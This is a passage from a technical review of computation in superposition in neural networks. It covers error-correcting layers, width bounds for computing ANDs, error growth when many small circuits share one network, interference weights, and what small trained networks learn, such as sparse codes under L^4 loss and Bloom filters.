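- At (0.5, 0) the second feature is absent, but at points just above it both are present.

An MLP layer followed by a linear readout is a continuous function. To rank the AND correctly, it would have to score the points just left of (0, 0.5) below the points just above (0.5, 0). By continuity, (0, 0.5) then can't score higher than (0.5, 0). But a correct ranking requires it to score higher, because only (0, 0.5) has both features. So no MLP layer, however wide, makes the AND separable. A similar argument shows that no MLP layer makes the OR separable.

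Hänni and colleagues state this result with a slightly different example, in which each feature requires a strictly positive coordinate. That example doesn't work as stated. Four neurons can compute the smaller of x and y as

½[ReLU(x+y) − ReLU(−x−y) − ReLU(x−y) − ReLU(y−x)],

which is positive exactly when both features are present. Their proof sketch assumes a gap between the two classes, which separability doesn't require. The practical point holds in both versions. Inputs with and without the AND can be arbitrarily close together, so no layer can read it to within less than 0.5, and a little noise is enough to reverse the ranking. Features that are readable to within a small ε do have a gap, so a layer can combine them at the cost of a larger error, and a correction layer can then reduce that error.

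### The correction layer

The correction layer of Hänni and colleagues gives every feature a new direction with random entries. Each entry is +1 or −1 with a total probability of p = 1/√(dk), and otherwise 0. A feature is thus connected to about √(d/k) of the d output units, and each unit to about m/√(dk) features. The layer then works as follows:

1. It reads all the features from the noisy input.
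2. Each unit adds up the readings of the features connected to it, with their signs. Reading and adding are both linear, so one d-by-d matrix does both, and the m readings never exist as separate numbers.
3. Each unit rounds its total to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2.

The rounding function is a staircase of four steps, each made from two ReLUs like the earlier one, so every unit needs eight neurons. Without noise, a unit's total is a whole number, because each present feature connected to it adds 1 or −1. The staircase is flat within 1/3 of each whole number, so it completely removes noise smaller than 1/3. To read a feature from the output, a later layer multiplies each unit connected to that feature by the feature's sign there, then averages the results.

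With d = 10,000 and k = 4, each feature is connected to about 50 units, and on a typical input only one or two units are connected to two active features. These units' totals of 0, 2 or −2 survive the rounding. A total of 3 would not, but only about one input in 200 has a unit connected to three active features.

Noise is a tighter constraint. A unit adds up about m/√(dk) reading errors with random signs, so if each has size ε, the noise on the unit is about ε√(m/√(dk)). For this to stay below 1/3, ε must be below roughly (dk)^(1/4)/(3√m). The theorem's condition is somewhat stricter, with k^(1/4) in the denominator. Interference can't be less than about 1/√d, so the layer can handle the most features when ε is 1/√d. That maximum is m of order d^1.5 when k is fixed, up to logarithmic factors.

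The theorem in the paper's appendix shows that the layer's output interference is at most of order log d × √(k/d) for any input noise within the tolerance. The main text is less precise and describes the layer as dividing the interference by a factor c, a large power of log d. If that were true at every noise level, a few layers in a row would push the interference below its floor. The factor c therefore applies only to interference that has grown well above the theorem's bound.

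Logarithmic factors and constants matter a great deal at realistic widths. The table continues the example with d = 10,000 and k = 4. It assumes a freshly encoded input, whose readings have noise of only √(k/d) = 0.02.

| Features (m) | Features per unit | Noise on a unit | Units more than 1/3 off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 100 | 0.20 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 500 | 0.45 | 46% |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 1.4 | 81% |

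Rounding is useless at d^1.5 features, the last row. Even with 20,000 features, where averaging over 50 units hides most of the mistakes, the readings come out with noise of about 0.025, slightly more than they had at the start. For the edge of a step to be four standard deviations away, m, the number of features, has to be below about 3,500, which is less than the width. With four active features, this stricter standard allows more features than units only at widths above about 80,000. The theorem establishes that correction is possible in very wide layers, but this design would work poorly in a layer of 10,000 units.

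### Running a deep circuit

Alternating correction layers with AND layers lets a network run a long computation in superposition. Hänni and colleagues consider Boolean circuits made of layers of gates such as AND and OR, each with at most two inputs. Each layer has m gates, and at most k of them output 1 on any given input. A network with 2L layers and a width of order m^(2/3)k², up to logarithmic factors, can run a circuit of L layers. L can be as large as any fixed power of m.

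Each circuit layer takes two network layers. The first computes the gates, which raises the interference to about k/√d, and the second brings it back down before the next gates use the results. The exponent 2/3 comes from this correction layer, because if a layer of width d can correct at most d^1.5 features, then m features need a width of m^(2/3). Computing the ANDs alone needs a width of only about √m.

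With a million gates per layer and k = 5, the formula gives a width of 250,000 if the logarithmic factors and constants are set to 1. At k = 10, it gives a width of one million, which is no smaller than using one neuron per gate. The result holds for all but a negligible fraction of the inputs on which the circuit stays sparse.

The proof of the deep-circuit theorem is a short sketch that inserts a correction layer after every AND layer but does not track the error through the whole network. The appendix proves the correction layer in more detail but supports parts of the AND argument only by analogy. Using untrained random layers to compute the ANDs also requires all activations to have nearly the same length, and the network that equalises their lengths adds two more layers.

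Adler and Shavit's design avoids accumulated error in another way. According to Shi and colleagues, each layer recovers the feature values exactly before encoding them again, so it passes no error to the next layer.

### Many small circuits in one network

A network can also control noise without dedicated correction layers. *Rotations in Superposition* followed earlier work by the same researchers on how errors spread when one large network runs many small ones, here called circuits. T circuits, each w neurons wide, share a network with d neurons per layer, and at most k circuits are active on any one input.

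With d = 10,000, w = 10, T = 10,000 and k = 5, the circuits together have 100,000 neurons per layer, ten times as many as the large network. The construction copies each circuit neuron onto several neurons in the large network, for example five, and recovers its value by averaging the copies. Any two circuits share at most one large-network neuron for each of their ten neurons. The assignment changes from layer to layer so that a circuit doesn't keep sharing neurons with the same other circuits. The large network's weights are the sum of all T circuits' weights, each spread over the copies of that circuit's neurons.

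Three kinds of error arise:

- **Overlap error** is signal that leaks from active circuits into others that share neurons with them. Relative to a signal of 1, its typical size is √(kw/d), or 0.07, in an inactive circuit. In an active circuit it is √((k−1)w/d), or 0.06.
- **Propagation error** is error from the previous layer that the weights carry forward.
- **ReLU activation error** arises when interference turns a neuron on or off that would otherwise have been in the opposite state. It adds nothing important, because the estimates of the other two errors already count the full interference on such neurons.

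Propagation error is the largest source of error, but it can't appear before layer 2. The input has no error, because the designer can choose how to encode it and can build the circuits' first matrix multiplication into that encoding. Layer 1 therefore has only overlap error. By layer 2, every inactive circuit holds a small error of about 0.07 where it should hold zeros.

Even when a circuit is inactive, its weights are still part of the large matrix. They multiply any signal that has leaked into the circuit and write the result to neurons that other circuits use. Each inactive circuit passes about √(w/d), or 3 percent, of its error to any other circuit. There are almost 10,000 inactive circuits, and their contributions, which have random signs, add up to √(Tw/d), or 3.2, times the error of one. The growth therefore depends on the total number of circuits T, even though only five are active.

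Unchecked, the error would grow by this factor at every layer. The construction prevents this by requiring that small disturbances have no effect on inactive circuits. Their neurons then stay on the flat part of the ReLU, and a large neuron that serves only inactive circuits outputs zero. The error in inactive circuits stays near 0.07. Each layer from the second onward still adds an error of about 0.22 to the active circuits, through the neurons they use. These errors are independent, so their squares add, and the total at layer l is about 0.22 × √(l−1).

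| Layer | Error without suppression | Error in active circuits with suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 0.45 |

All these figures are correct only up to constants. This is partial correction by the definition above, because the flat part of the ReLU removes the error in inactive circuits at every layer, but nothing removes it in active ones.

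### When the suppression fails

*Rotations in Superposition* reports a test of this construction with hand-set weights. A network with 1,000 neurons per layer ran 557 circuits of width 4, with six copies of each circuit neuron. At each layer, every circuit rotated a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle if a signal marked the circuit as active.

On average, the circuits did better than a constant guess for the first three of five rotations, or the first four when only one circuit was active. The worst circuits failed earlier. With one active circuit, all 557 passed for two rotations, but with three active, at least one failed on the first rotation.

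The calculation predicts that the squared error grows linearly with depth, but in the test it grew faster. The noise became large enough to switch on neurons that should have stayed at zero, and these passed on more noise, which switched on still more neurons. The post calls this a "seizure". The test also showed that the calculation was missing an assumption, that active circuits do not amplify noise themselves. If they did, even a tiny error would eventually swamp the signal in a deep enough network.

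One of the authors said in the comments that the predictions work when T(w/d)² is below 0.004. In a network with 1,000 neurons, this allows 250 circuits of width 4, which have 1,000 neurons in total and would fit without superposition. Wider networks leave more room for superposition. In the example with 10,000 neurons, T(w/d)² is 0.01, which is above the limit, so the table's errors for the deeper layers are probably too low.

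Such failures are one reason to look for designs without noise. *block structured computation in superposition* describes one for the case where only one circuit is active. It divides the layer into d/w blocks of w neurons and gives each circuit its own pair of blocks. The circuit's activations alternate between the two, and at every step a large negative bias sets all blocks except the destination to zero. Leaked signal never reaches the next layer, so the result is exact. The post argues that noise in intermediate layers makes it hard to get concrete numbers, because neural networks can magnify small errors enormously. A single-layer test fitted 16,384 circuits of width 8 into 1,024 neurons, plus 256 for the labels that identify the blocks. The design doesn't extend directly to several active circuits, and the input has to specify which circuit to run, which a real network would have to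 compute.

### Does each circuit have to use few neurons?

This calculation led to the prediction that each circuit in such a network uses only a small fraction of the neurons. An active circuit's neurons have to let signal through, and any connection that lets signal through also lets noise through. In the example, each circuit uses 50 of the 10,000 neurons, so with five active circuits, at most 250 neurons, or 2.5 percent, let noise through. If each circuit used half the neurons, almost all of them would let noise through when five circuits were active, and the error would again grow about 3.2-fold per layer.

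MLP neurons in GPT-2 are active about 20 percent of the time, which seems too often for them to block noise by being inactive. The paper responds that a network can also get a flat region from several active neurons. In the two-ReLU step, for example, both neurons are on in the upper flat region. Circuits could use such pairs instead of single neurons, and the pairs would block noise even though they fire often.

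The reply is sound, but it makes the prediction harder to test. Firing rates are no longer evidence for or against it. Testing it now requires counting the neurons each circuit uses, which means identifying the circuits first. The authors also leave open whether softmax or layer normalisation, which rescales the activations, could suppress noise in some other way.

The all-pairs network of Newgas, in which every neuron contributes to every output, is weak evidence against this account for deeper networks. It had only one computing layer, and the largest error doesn't appear until the second, so it had no accumulated noise to block. Training produced the all-pairs design even when the layer had one neuron for every pair and could have solved the task perfectly by keeping the pairs separate.

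Hänni and colleagues expect that networks relying heavily on superposition will rarely confine a feature to one or a few neurons. This is compatible with the previous prediction, though it sounds like the opposite, because each feature in their correction layer connects to √(d/k) units, and 50 out of 10,000 is many units but a small share of the layer.

*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a trained network that spreads its computations over neurons much as the random codes of Hänni and colleagues do. The paper leaves open whether training a deeper network would produce anything like their correction layers.

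### Weights that carry interference

The same leftover weights make it harder for researchers to understand a network from its weights alone. They can calculate how strongly a feature in one layer affects a feature in the next by multiplying the first feature's direction by the weight matrix and then by the second feature's readout vector. In superposition, the result is usually nonzero even for unrelated features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note whose claims they ask readers to treat with low confidence. The example with 10,000 circuits has about 100 million ordered pairs of different circuits. None of these pairs are meant to interact, but many are connected by interference weights.

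Olah and colleagues compare two definitions of interference in a weight. Under one, the interference is the difference between the observed weight and the weight the network would have if its features didn't have to share dimensions. Under the other, a weight counts as real only if removing it makes the training loss clearly worse. The two definitions can classify the same weight differently, and both take a lot of computation to apply. With ten million features in each layer, there are 10¹⁴ possible connections to check.

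In a small network that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions, real weights were easy to tell apart from interference weights. When Olah and colleagues trained a second copy from a different random start, the real weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder task, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and varied connections between them, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding small weights would remove some real connections and keep some noise. Ranking weights by their typical effect, instead of their size alone, may work better.

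Error correction could make this problem worse. If the next layer's ReLUs are flat where the interference arrives, even a large interference weight has no effect on the output, so shrinking it would do little to reduce the training loss. Olah and colleagues did not test this.

They do give a reason to doubt one assumption of the circuit construction, that a network's weights are the sum of its circuits' weights. Suppose two features share one dimension in opposite directions, and the network has to double both. A single weight of 2 is enough, but adding one weight per feature would give 4. Circuits that do similar things can share weights in this way. The estimate of propagation error would then be too high, because it treats all T circuits as independent.

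## Limits on how many computed outputs a layer can pass on

The capacity of a layer can mean how many directions fit into it, how many features a later layer can read from it, or how many new outputs it can compute and pass on. In 10,000 dimensions, about 3 × 10⁴³ random directions are likely to have all their overlaps below 0.2. With five features active and an error of 0.5, the linear readout of Garg and colleagues works for about 7 × 10¹⁰ features. But a layer with a 10,000-by-10,000 weight matrix and 8 bits per weight can compute at most about 34 million ANDs if it must be able to compute any list of them in any order. Doubling the width squares the number of directions and the number of readable features, but roughly quadruples the number of outputs.

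### Counting the bits in the weights

The limit on outputs comes from Adler and Shavit, who count how many different tasks a single architecture has to handle. Take a fixed list of m′ pairs of input features. The network must output the AND of every pair, and the task also specifies which output position carries which AND. Three ANDs can go into three positions in six ways, and m′ ANDs can go into m′ positions in m′! ways. Each ordering is a different function, so it needs different weights. Since B bits can distinguish at most 2^B settings of the weights, an architecture that can produce every ordering needs at least

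log₂(m′!) ≈ m′ log₂ m′ − 1.44m′

bits. For a million ANDs this is 18.5 million bits. The activation function and the pattern of connections don't matter, because the argument counts only settings of the weights.

If a network has a fixed number of d-by-d matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight, its weights hold a number of bits proportional to d², so its width d must be at least of order √(m′ log m′). With a single matrix, a million ANDs need a width of about 4,300 at one bit per weight, or 1,500 at eight bits. Both conditions are necessary for the bound, because a network with 100 matrices could hold the same bits at a tenth of the width, and a weight with unlimited precision could hold any number of bits.

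Allowing mistakes lowers the bound only slightly. Adler and Shavit test the network on m′ inputs, each of which activates exactly one of the listed pairs, because on most other pairs of active features every correct output is zero, and a network that always output zero would score well. They then choose a set of orderings that works like an error-correcting code, in which any two orderings differ on more than twice as many test inputs as the network may get wrong. The network's outputs are then always closer to those of the intended ordering than to those of any other in the set, so the weights must still encode which ordering was intended. At an error rate of 10 percent, a million ANDs still require about 14.5 million bits.

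Many of these bits come from the ordering. If the network can compute the right ANDs in any order, the count is the number of ways to choose m′ pairs from all possible pairs. Choosing a million of the 50 million pairs of 10,000 inputs takes about 7 million bits. Adler and Shavit prove a bound of order m′ bits for this unordered version when the error rate is below one in eight and the list covers at most half of all pairs. The width must then be at least of order √m′, so the square law still holds, without the logarithm.

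### Moving features without leaving an error

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to the bound, with a width of order √m′ log m′ and a constant number of layers. It computes any list of ANDs without error when at most two inputs are active, and both its inputs and outputs are in superposition.

Each feature has a code, which is a random set of about log m of the d coordinates. An active feature writes a 1 on each coordinate in its code. To read a feature, the network averages the coordinates in that feature's code. The average is about 1 if the feature is active. If the feature is inactive, the average is close to 0 because its code shares few coordinates with any other feature's code.

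The required width d is easiest to derive for a task without gates, where the network only rewrites each active feature in the code of another feature. Suppose there are a million features, each code has 20 coordinates, and two features are active. Each coordinate then belongs to the codes of about 2 × 10⁷/d features. The code of an inactive feature shares a coordinate with an active one with probability about 800/d, and the inactive feature is then read as 0.05. Multiplying these three numbers gives an average noise of 8 × 10⁸/d² on each output coordinate. In general, for m features, the noise grows as m log² m/d², so it stays below a fixed limit if d is of order √m log m.

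Two layers of ReLUs then remove the noise by mapping every coordinate at or below 1/4 to exactly 0 and those at or above 3/4 to exactly 1. In the example, the average noise falls below 1/4 at a width of about 57,000. The noise in individual coordinates varies around this average, so keeping it below 1/4 in every coordinate on 99 percent of inputs requires a width of about 300,000. Using one neuron per feature would require a width of a million, so at this size the construction saves much less than its growth rate suggests.

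Exact recovery is compatible with the lower bound on interference because the network only has to identify which features are present. Every coordinate is exactly 0 or 1 after the cleaning step, so the next stage starts with no noise from the previous one, and any number of stages can follow. Randomly drawn codes can fail, but a designer can test a stage on every pair of active inputs and draw new codes if it fails.

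### Routing inputs to their gates

To compute ANDs, the network assigns each output a random set of about log m′ coordinates, called its output channel. The readings of the gate's two inputs are added on those coordinates, and a bias of −1 followed by a ReLU on every coordinate leaves only the AND. The network then reads each output by averaging over its channel, writes the outputs in new codes and filters out the interference. A single d-by-d matrix does both the reading and the writing, as in the correction layer described earlier.

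This works well only if each input affects few outputs, a number that Adler and Shavit call its influence. Take a million outputs and a width of 20,000, ignoring constant factors. An input that feeds 32 gates writes to 32 channels of 20 coordinates, or 640 in all. Two such inputs that share no gate still overlap on about 640²/20,000 ≈ 20 coordinates, as many as a whole channel has. With more influence, these accidental overlaps would overwhelm the real signals. The limit is m′^(1/4), which is 32 for a million outputs, and the construction treats gates differently depending on which side of it their inputs fall:

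- **Both inputs at or below the limit.** The network uses output channels as described.
- **Both inputs above the limit.** Each input gets one random code whatever gates it feeds, and the coordinates that two codes share carry their AND, as in universal AND. This is affordable because a million gates have room for at most about 63,000 such inputs.
- **One input on each side.** The high-influence input keeps its own code, and the network routes the low-influence input to coordinates within that code.

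Gates that combine a high-influence input with a low-influence one cause trouble when the high-influence input feeds more than √m′ outputs, or 1,000 here, because too many other inputs then share its code. The network encodes these few inputs on separate coordinates and gives them much denser codes in the gate layer. If two of them are active together, a large share of the neurons respond, and a detector neuron switches off every output in this group. Those outputs should be off, because the only two active inputs are both high-influence and so no gate in the group has both inputs on.

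### Many small circuits

The network from the previous section, which runs T small circuits of width w with at most k active, has a similar limit. Its typical error in an active circuit is about √(kTw²/d²) per layer from the second layer onward. Keeping this small requires T to be well below d²/(kw²), but the error also has to stay small for the unluckiest combination of active circuits. There are roughly T^k combinations, and the largest of that many normally distributed errors is about √(k ln T) times the typical one, ignoring constants. The number of circuits is therefore limited to about

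T ≤ d²/(k²w²),

up to logarithmic factors.

Parameter counting gives the same dependence on width. Each small circuit has w² weights per layer and the large network has d², so if the small circuits' weights are arbitrary, Tw² can't exceed d² by more than a constant factor. The extra k² comes from controlling interference.

With d = 10,000, w = 10, T = 10,000 and k = 5, the small circuits have a million weights per layer in total, 1 percent as many as the large network. The typical error is 0.22, which is tolerable in a single layer. The worst-case estimate is 6.8 times larger, about 1.5, which exceeds the signal of 1, so the network would fail on some inputs. This estimate is rough because errors on different inputs depend on the same layout, so they are not fully independent. Reducing the worst-case estimate to 0.5 would limit T to about 1,400. Those circuits would have 14,000 neurons per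 layer in total, only 1.4 times the width of the large network.

### Why universal AND can be narrower

Universal AND seems to break the limit. It makes all m(m−1)/2 pairwise ANDs readable in a layer whose width, for fixed k, grows only as a power of log m, or roughly as √m when the inputs overlap. For that many outputs, the formula √(m′ log m′) gives a width that grows slightly faster than m. With 1,000 inputs and 499,500 ANDs, that width is about 3,100.

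The two results concern different tasks. Universal AND always computes the same complete set of pairs, in whatever arrangement the random connections produce. Since this is the only function it has to compute, specifying the function takes zero bits. The lower bound applies to an architecture that must be able to produce any requested ordering. A later layer that needs particular ANDs in particular places has to select them with its own weights, which must store the bits that specify the selection.

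Adler and Shavit give a narrower explanation for an early version of universal AND, which kept its inputs and outputs separate instead of in superposition. With separate outputs, the readout's weights can encode the selection. The readout has one row of d weights for each output, or m′d weights in total, so the count requires a width of only about log m′. This doesn't explain why the version with overlapping inputs, whose ANDs share neurons, also needs less width than the formula. Newgas treats the readout as a stand-in for a probe or for later layers that need a large fraction of the ANDs, and attributes the bottleneck to the neurons.

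Shi and colleagues also attribute the discrepancy to the difference between a fixed collection and an arbitrary choice. They rule out the explanation that one result is exact and the other approximate, because a cut-off at 0.5 makes any reading with an error below 0.5 exact. The deep-circuit theorem of Hänni and colleagues fits this account, since it has to handle any choice of gates and its width of m^(2/3) stays above the lower bound.

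Reading ANDs takes little width, even without a layer that computes them first. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) store features along random directions and give each AND its own unit, which adds the readings of its two features and compares the sum with a cut-off. For a million features with 20 active, their leading-order formulas give widths between about 3,200 and 5,400. The lower figures require an optimised cut-off instead of the midpoint, 1.5.

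The required width also depends on how errors are counted. One unusually high reading of an absent feature can make its ANDs with several active features wrong. Rare inputs with many errors raise the average, so bringing the expected number of errors close to zero takes more width than making an error-free output very likely. When the number of features m is large and the number of active features k is comparatively small, the four combinations of cut-off and criterion require 2, 4, 8 or 16 times k ln m dimensions. The number of readable ANDs therefore grows exponentially with d/k, where d is the number of dimensions. These figures cover only the width of the stored vector. Reading all 5 × 10¹¹ ANDs of a million features would take one unit per AND, and the result does not limit how many outputs those units could pass on through shared neurons.

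### The widths side by side

The table omits constant factors except in the row for Li and colleagues, and "~" means that it also omits logarithmic factors.

| Source | Task | Active features | Error guarantee | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Read m stored features | k | Within ε on every input | k² log m/ε² |
| Li and colleagues | Read all pairwise ANDs, one unit each | k, chosen at random | No errors with high probability, or expected errors near zero | 2 to 16 × k ln m |
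| Hänni and colleagues | Compute all pairwise ANDs, separate inputs | Fixed k | Within ε on every input | log⁸ m/ε² |
| Hänni and colleagues | Compute all pairwise ANDs, overlapping inputs | Fixed k | Within ε on every input | ~√m/ε² |
| Hänni and colleagues | Run any deep circuit with m gates per layer | k in every layer | Small error on all but a negligible fraction of inputs | ~m^(2/3)k² |
| Adler and Shavit, construction | Compute any ordered list of m′ ANDs | 2 | Exact on every input | √m′ log m′ |
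| Adler and Shavit, lower bound | Compute any ordered list of m′ ANDs | 2 | Correct on more than half of the test inputs | At least √(m′ log m′) |
| Circuit estimate above | Run T circuits of width w | k circuits | Small error on every input, by estimate | ~kw√T |

### What the bounds leave open

The lower bound doesn't apply to a network built for a single task. Even within the family of orderings, it covers almost all members but not every one, and an ordering with a simple rule could have a short description. A trained language model is also a single function, so the bound applies to what its architecture could have learned, not directly to the finished model. To close this gap, Adler and Shavit suggest that the architecture would need on the order of r log r bits if training on differently shuffled versions of a text of r words always produced clearly different models. They don't prove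 that training would do this. They also read their bound as a limit on compressing models, but Shi and colleagues point out that applying it to pruning or distillation requires showing that the model's task meets the theorem's conditions.

The exact construction needs a much wider network when more features can be active at once. The detector that switches off a group of gates works only with two active inputs, because a third could belong to a gate that should be on. For larger k, Adler and Shavit build many copies of the network and distribute the inputs among them at random, so that every active pair appears in some copy without the other active inputs. This multiplies the width by about k·2^k·log m, or 2,200 for five active features and a million inputs. With other constants set to 1, the construction would then use fewer neurons than one per gate only when computing billions of ANDs.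 In the deep-circuit construction of Hänni and colleagues, the width grows only as k², but it depends on a larger power of m, and the construction can fail on some inputs.

Some dependence on sparsity is probably unavoidable. Adler and Shavit report that if one layer could compute arbitrary lists of ANDs with even modest superposition and no limit on k, the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture would be false. Under this conjecture from complexity theory, no algorithm for finding two vectors with no 1 in the same position in a list of vectors of zeros and ones is much faster than comparing all pairs. The conjecture does not settle whether the required layer size has to grow exponentially with k.

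Every result in the table about computing or reading ANDs also assumes that each feature is either present or absent. The exact construction depends on this assumption because its cleaning step, like the two-ReLU step described earlier, removes differences in feature strength along with the noise.

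## What small trained networks learn to do

The constructions in the previous sections do not show what networks learn through training. A low loss does not settle this, since a network can often lower its loss in ways the experimenter did not intend. Stronger evidence comes from finding the mechanism in the weights, changing it, and checking that the output changes as predicted.

A trained network may only partly match one built by hand for the same task. The post *Computation in Superposition* compares a hand-built network that recognises valid pairs of first and last names with a network trained to do the same. The trained network used the hand-built mechanism in part, but some of its neurons followed a different strategy that didn't involve superposition.

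### A gain that came from the target

Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 ReLU neurons on 100 sparse inputs, each between −1 and 1 when active. The network had to output x + ReLU(x) for every input x. A residual connection carried x past the neurons, so they only had to compute the 100 ReLUs. The obvious strategy is to use one neuron for each of 50 inputs and leave out the other 50. An omitted input has a mean squared error of 1/6 when active, so the average over all inputs is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network's error was about 0.06, and it treated all 100 inputs alike, so it appeared to compute more ReLUs than it had neurons.

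Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the gain to a side effect of the setup. A fixed random matrix gave each input a direction in 1,000 dimensions, and the transpose of that matrix read the outputs back. These directions overlap by about 1/√1,000, or 0.03, so the residual connection passed on each input x plus small amounts of the other inputs. To reach the target, the neurons had to produce ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M corrects for these overlaps.

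Surprisingly, this extra term, M, makes a low loss easier to reach. When a single positive input is active, the neurons have to reproduce one column of the identity matrix plus M, and 50 neurons can cover only 50 independent directions of that 100-by-100 matrix. Without M, all directions matter equally, so the network loses half of the total whichever 50 it drops. Adding M makes the directions unequal, so the network can drop the 50 that matter least. If it does this and outputs zero for negative inputs, an idealised calculation gives a loss of about 0.065.

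The experiments fit this explanation. With M set to zero, training no longer beat the baseline. When Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with M and then continued training without it, the loss rose back to the baseline or above, so training without M did not fall short just because it failed to find a good solution. The advantage was largest when the entries of M were typically about 0.03 in size. Shi and colleagues note that these curves come from single runs without error bars and that the full mechanism remained unresolved. Still, the case shows that neither a low loss nor equal treatment of all features proves that a network computes in superposition.

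### Why the loss exponent matters

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual connection, which also removed M. (Heimersheim is an author of all three papers.) Their network has 50 ReLU neurons without biases and must output ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs, each active 2 percent of the time. The network learned half of the features and ignored the rest when trained on squared error, but learned all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error.

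The exponent matters because sharing neurons can't reduce the squared error below what ignoring half of the features achieves. Suppose one input is active with value 1. The outputs depend linearly on 50 neuron values, so the 100-by-100 table of responses, with one row for each possible active input, has rank at most 50. The ideal table is the identity matrix, and any table of rank at most 50 differs from it by a total squared error of at least 50, or 0.5 per input. Ignoring half of the features achieves this minimum.

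The table compares the two strategies for one active input. For the shared cases, it assumes each feature leaks equally into all the others.

| Strategy | Active output (should be 1) | Size of each other output (should be 0) | Sum of squared errors | Sum of fourth powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve 50 features, ignore 50 | 1 or 0 | 0 | 0.5 on average | 0.5 on average |
| Share evenly, best for squared error | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
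| Share evenly, best for fourth powers | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.006 |

Under squared error, sharing neurons between features at best matches using separate neurons, and probably does worse because active features that share neurons collide. The fourth power penalizes one large error far more than many small ones, so sharing gives a much lower loss. Every exponent that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried between 2.5 and 8 gave the same result. The standard deviation of the error across features was 3 to 5 percent of its mean, compared with about 100 percent under squared error.

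The calculation also accounts for a systematic error in the trained network, which shrinks its outputs. For positive inputs, the output rises with a slope of about 0.81 instead of 1, close to the 0.82 in the table. A steeper slope would bring the active output closer to its target but increase the leaks into the other 99 outputs.

Elhage and colleagues found sharing under ordinary squared error, but their networks had a ReLU at the output, which removed small leaks. Here the output is linear, so every leak adds to the error. The shared solution in the last row has a higher squared error than ignoring half of the features. Whether it is better in practice depends on what reads the outputs. A later layer with a threshold could remove leaks of 0.08, but no later layer could restore a feature the network had ignored.

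### The code behind the outputs

The input weights of the network trained on fourth powers cluster around 0.34 and −0.02. Each feature has large weights on 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron has large weights from 10 to 12 features. When a feature is positive, the neurons on which it has large weights respond, and the ReLU sets the others to zero. This resembles the sparse random codes that Hänni and colleagues proposed for universal AND, though the inputs here vary continuously.

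The output weights almost equal a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, with a cosine similarity of 0.996. A pseudoinverse is the linear map that comes closest to undoing another linear map. Because the codes overlap little, each feature's readout vector reads from nearly the same neurons that the feature activates. Replacing the trained output weights with a scaled pseudoinverse raised the loss by only 15 percent.

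Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested the code by placing the neuron values produced by one feature on the neurons of another. For every pair of features with codes of equal length, the largest output then belonged to the feature whose neurons received the values. The choice of neurons therefore determines which feature the network outputs, and the exact values hardly matter.

Next, they rebuilt the network from its code and just three numbers: one value for the large input weights, one for the small ones, and a scale for the output. The losses below are relative to the trained network's loss.

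| Network | Loss |
|---|---|
| Trained network | 1 |
| Trained code with three numbers | 1.13 |
| Best designed code with three numbers | 1.12 |
| Random code with three numbers | 1.90 |
| Half the features served, a constant guess for the rest | about 26 |
| Half the features served, the rest ignored | about 28 |
| Random network | about 56 |

The best designed code gives every feature five neurons, uses the neurons evenly and keeps overlaps between codes small. It does as well as the learned code, so training did not need to find one particular assignment of features to neurons. The large input weights vary, and forcing them all to a single value makes the network worse. Neurons that serve more features tend to have smaller weights, which accounts for about two thirds of this variation. The rest is unexplained.

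This is much better evidence than the original loss comparison because the mechanism predicts both the loss and the effect of an intervention. But it comes from a small network on an artificial task. A network ten times larger, with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, also spread its error evenly, though Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not check whether it used the same kind of code.

### A network that learns a Bloom filter

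Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters*, found a similar code on a different task. The network receives the sum of a few tokens from a large vocabulary, each scaled by a random positive strength. It must assign equal probability to those tokens, whatever their strengths, and none to the others. So it must identify which features are active but doesn't need to recover their values.

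A Bloom filter is a classical data structure for storing a set. Each possible item has a code, which is a fixed random selection of positions, and storing an item marks all the positions in its code. An item passes the membership test if all its positions are marked. The test never misses a stored item, but it can wrongly accept another item if the stored codes together cover all its positions.

The trained network works in much the same way. Its input weights fall into two groups, which define a code for each token. Where several active codes overlap, the incoming signal is stronger, and the hidden layer cuts off the excess so all marked positions have similar values. The output then measures how much of each token's code is marked. The large output weights connect exactly the same tokens and neurons as the large input weights.

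The network's mistakes also match the tokens' codes. The network usually gives the chosen tokens nearly equal probabilities. Occasionally it gives one extra token an equal share too, and in the example Gibson examined, the chosen tokens' codes together covered that token's whole code. Tokens with one uncovered position received smaller, similar shares.

Suppose a layer has 100 positions, each code uses 10 of them, and five tokens are active. The active tokens mark about 41 positions, so the chance that all 10 of a wrong token's positions are marked, and that it therefore passes the test, is about 0.41¹⁰, or 1 in 7,500. Doubling both the layer and the codes lowers this to about 1 in 57 million. Gibson contrasts this rapid fall with the slow decline of interference between random directions. The difference is partly due to what is measured, because the chance of error when a threshold is applied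 to random directions also falls exponentially as the width grows.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim cite Gibson's network as a concurrent example of computation in superposition that arose in training. Gibson's account explains why the network seldom gives wrong tokens much probability, but not why its outputs are more equal than the variation in its weights would suggest. Gibson says there is no evidence that language models use Bloom filters.

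### Shared neurons for the inputs of an AND

Adler and Shavit's construction sends the two inputs of each AND to the same set of neurons. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025), Adler, Alistarh and Shavit looked for this pattern in trained networks. One of their networks has 16 inputs, 16 neurons and one output. It learned a formula that pairs the inputs into eight ANDs and is true when at least one AND is true.

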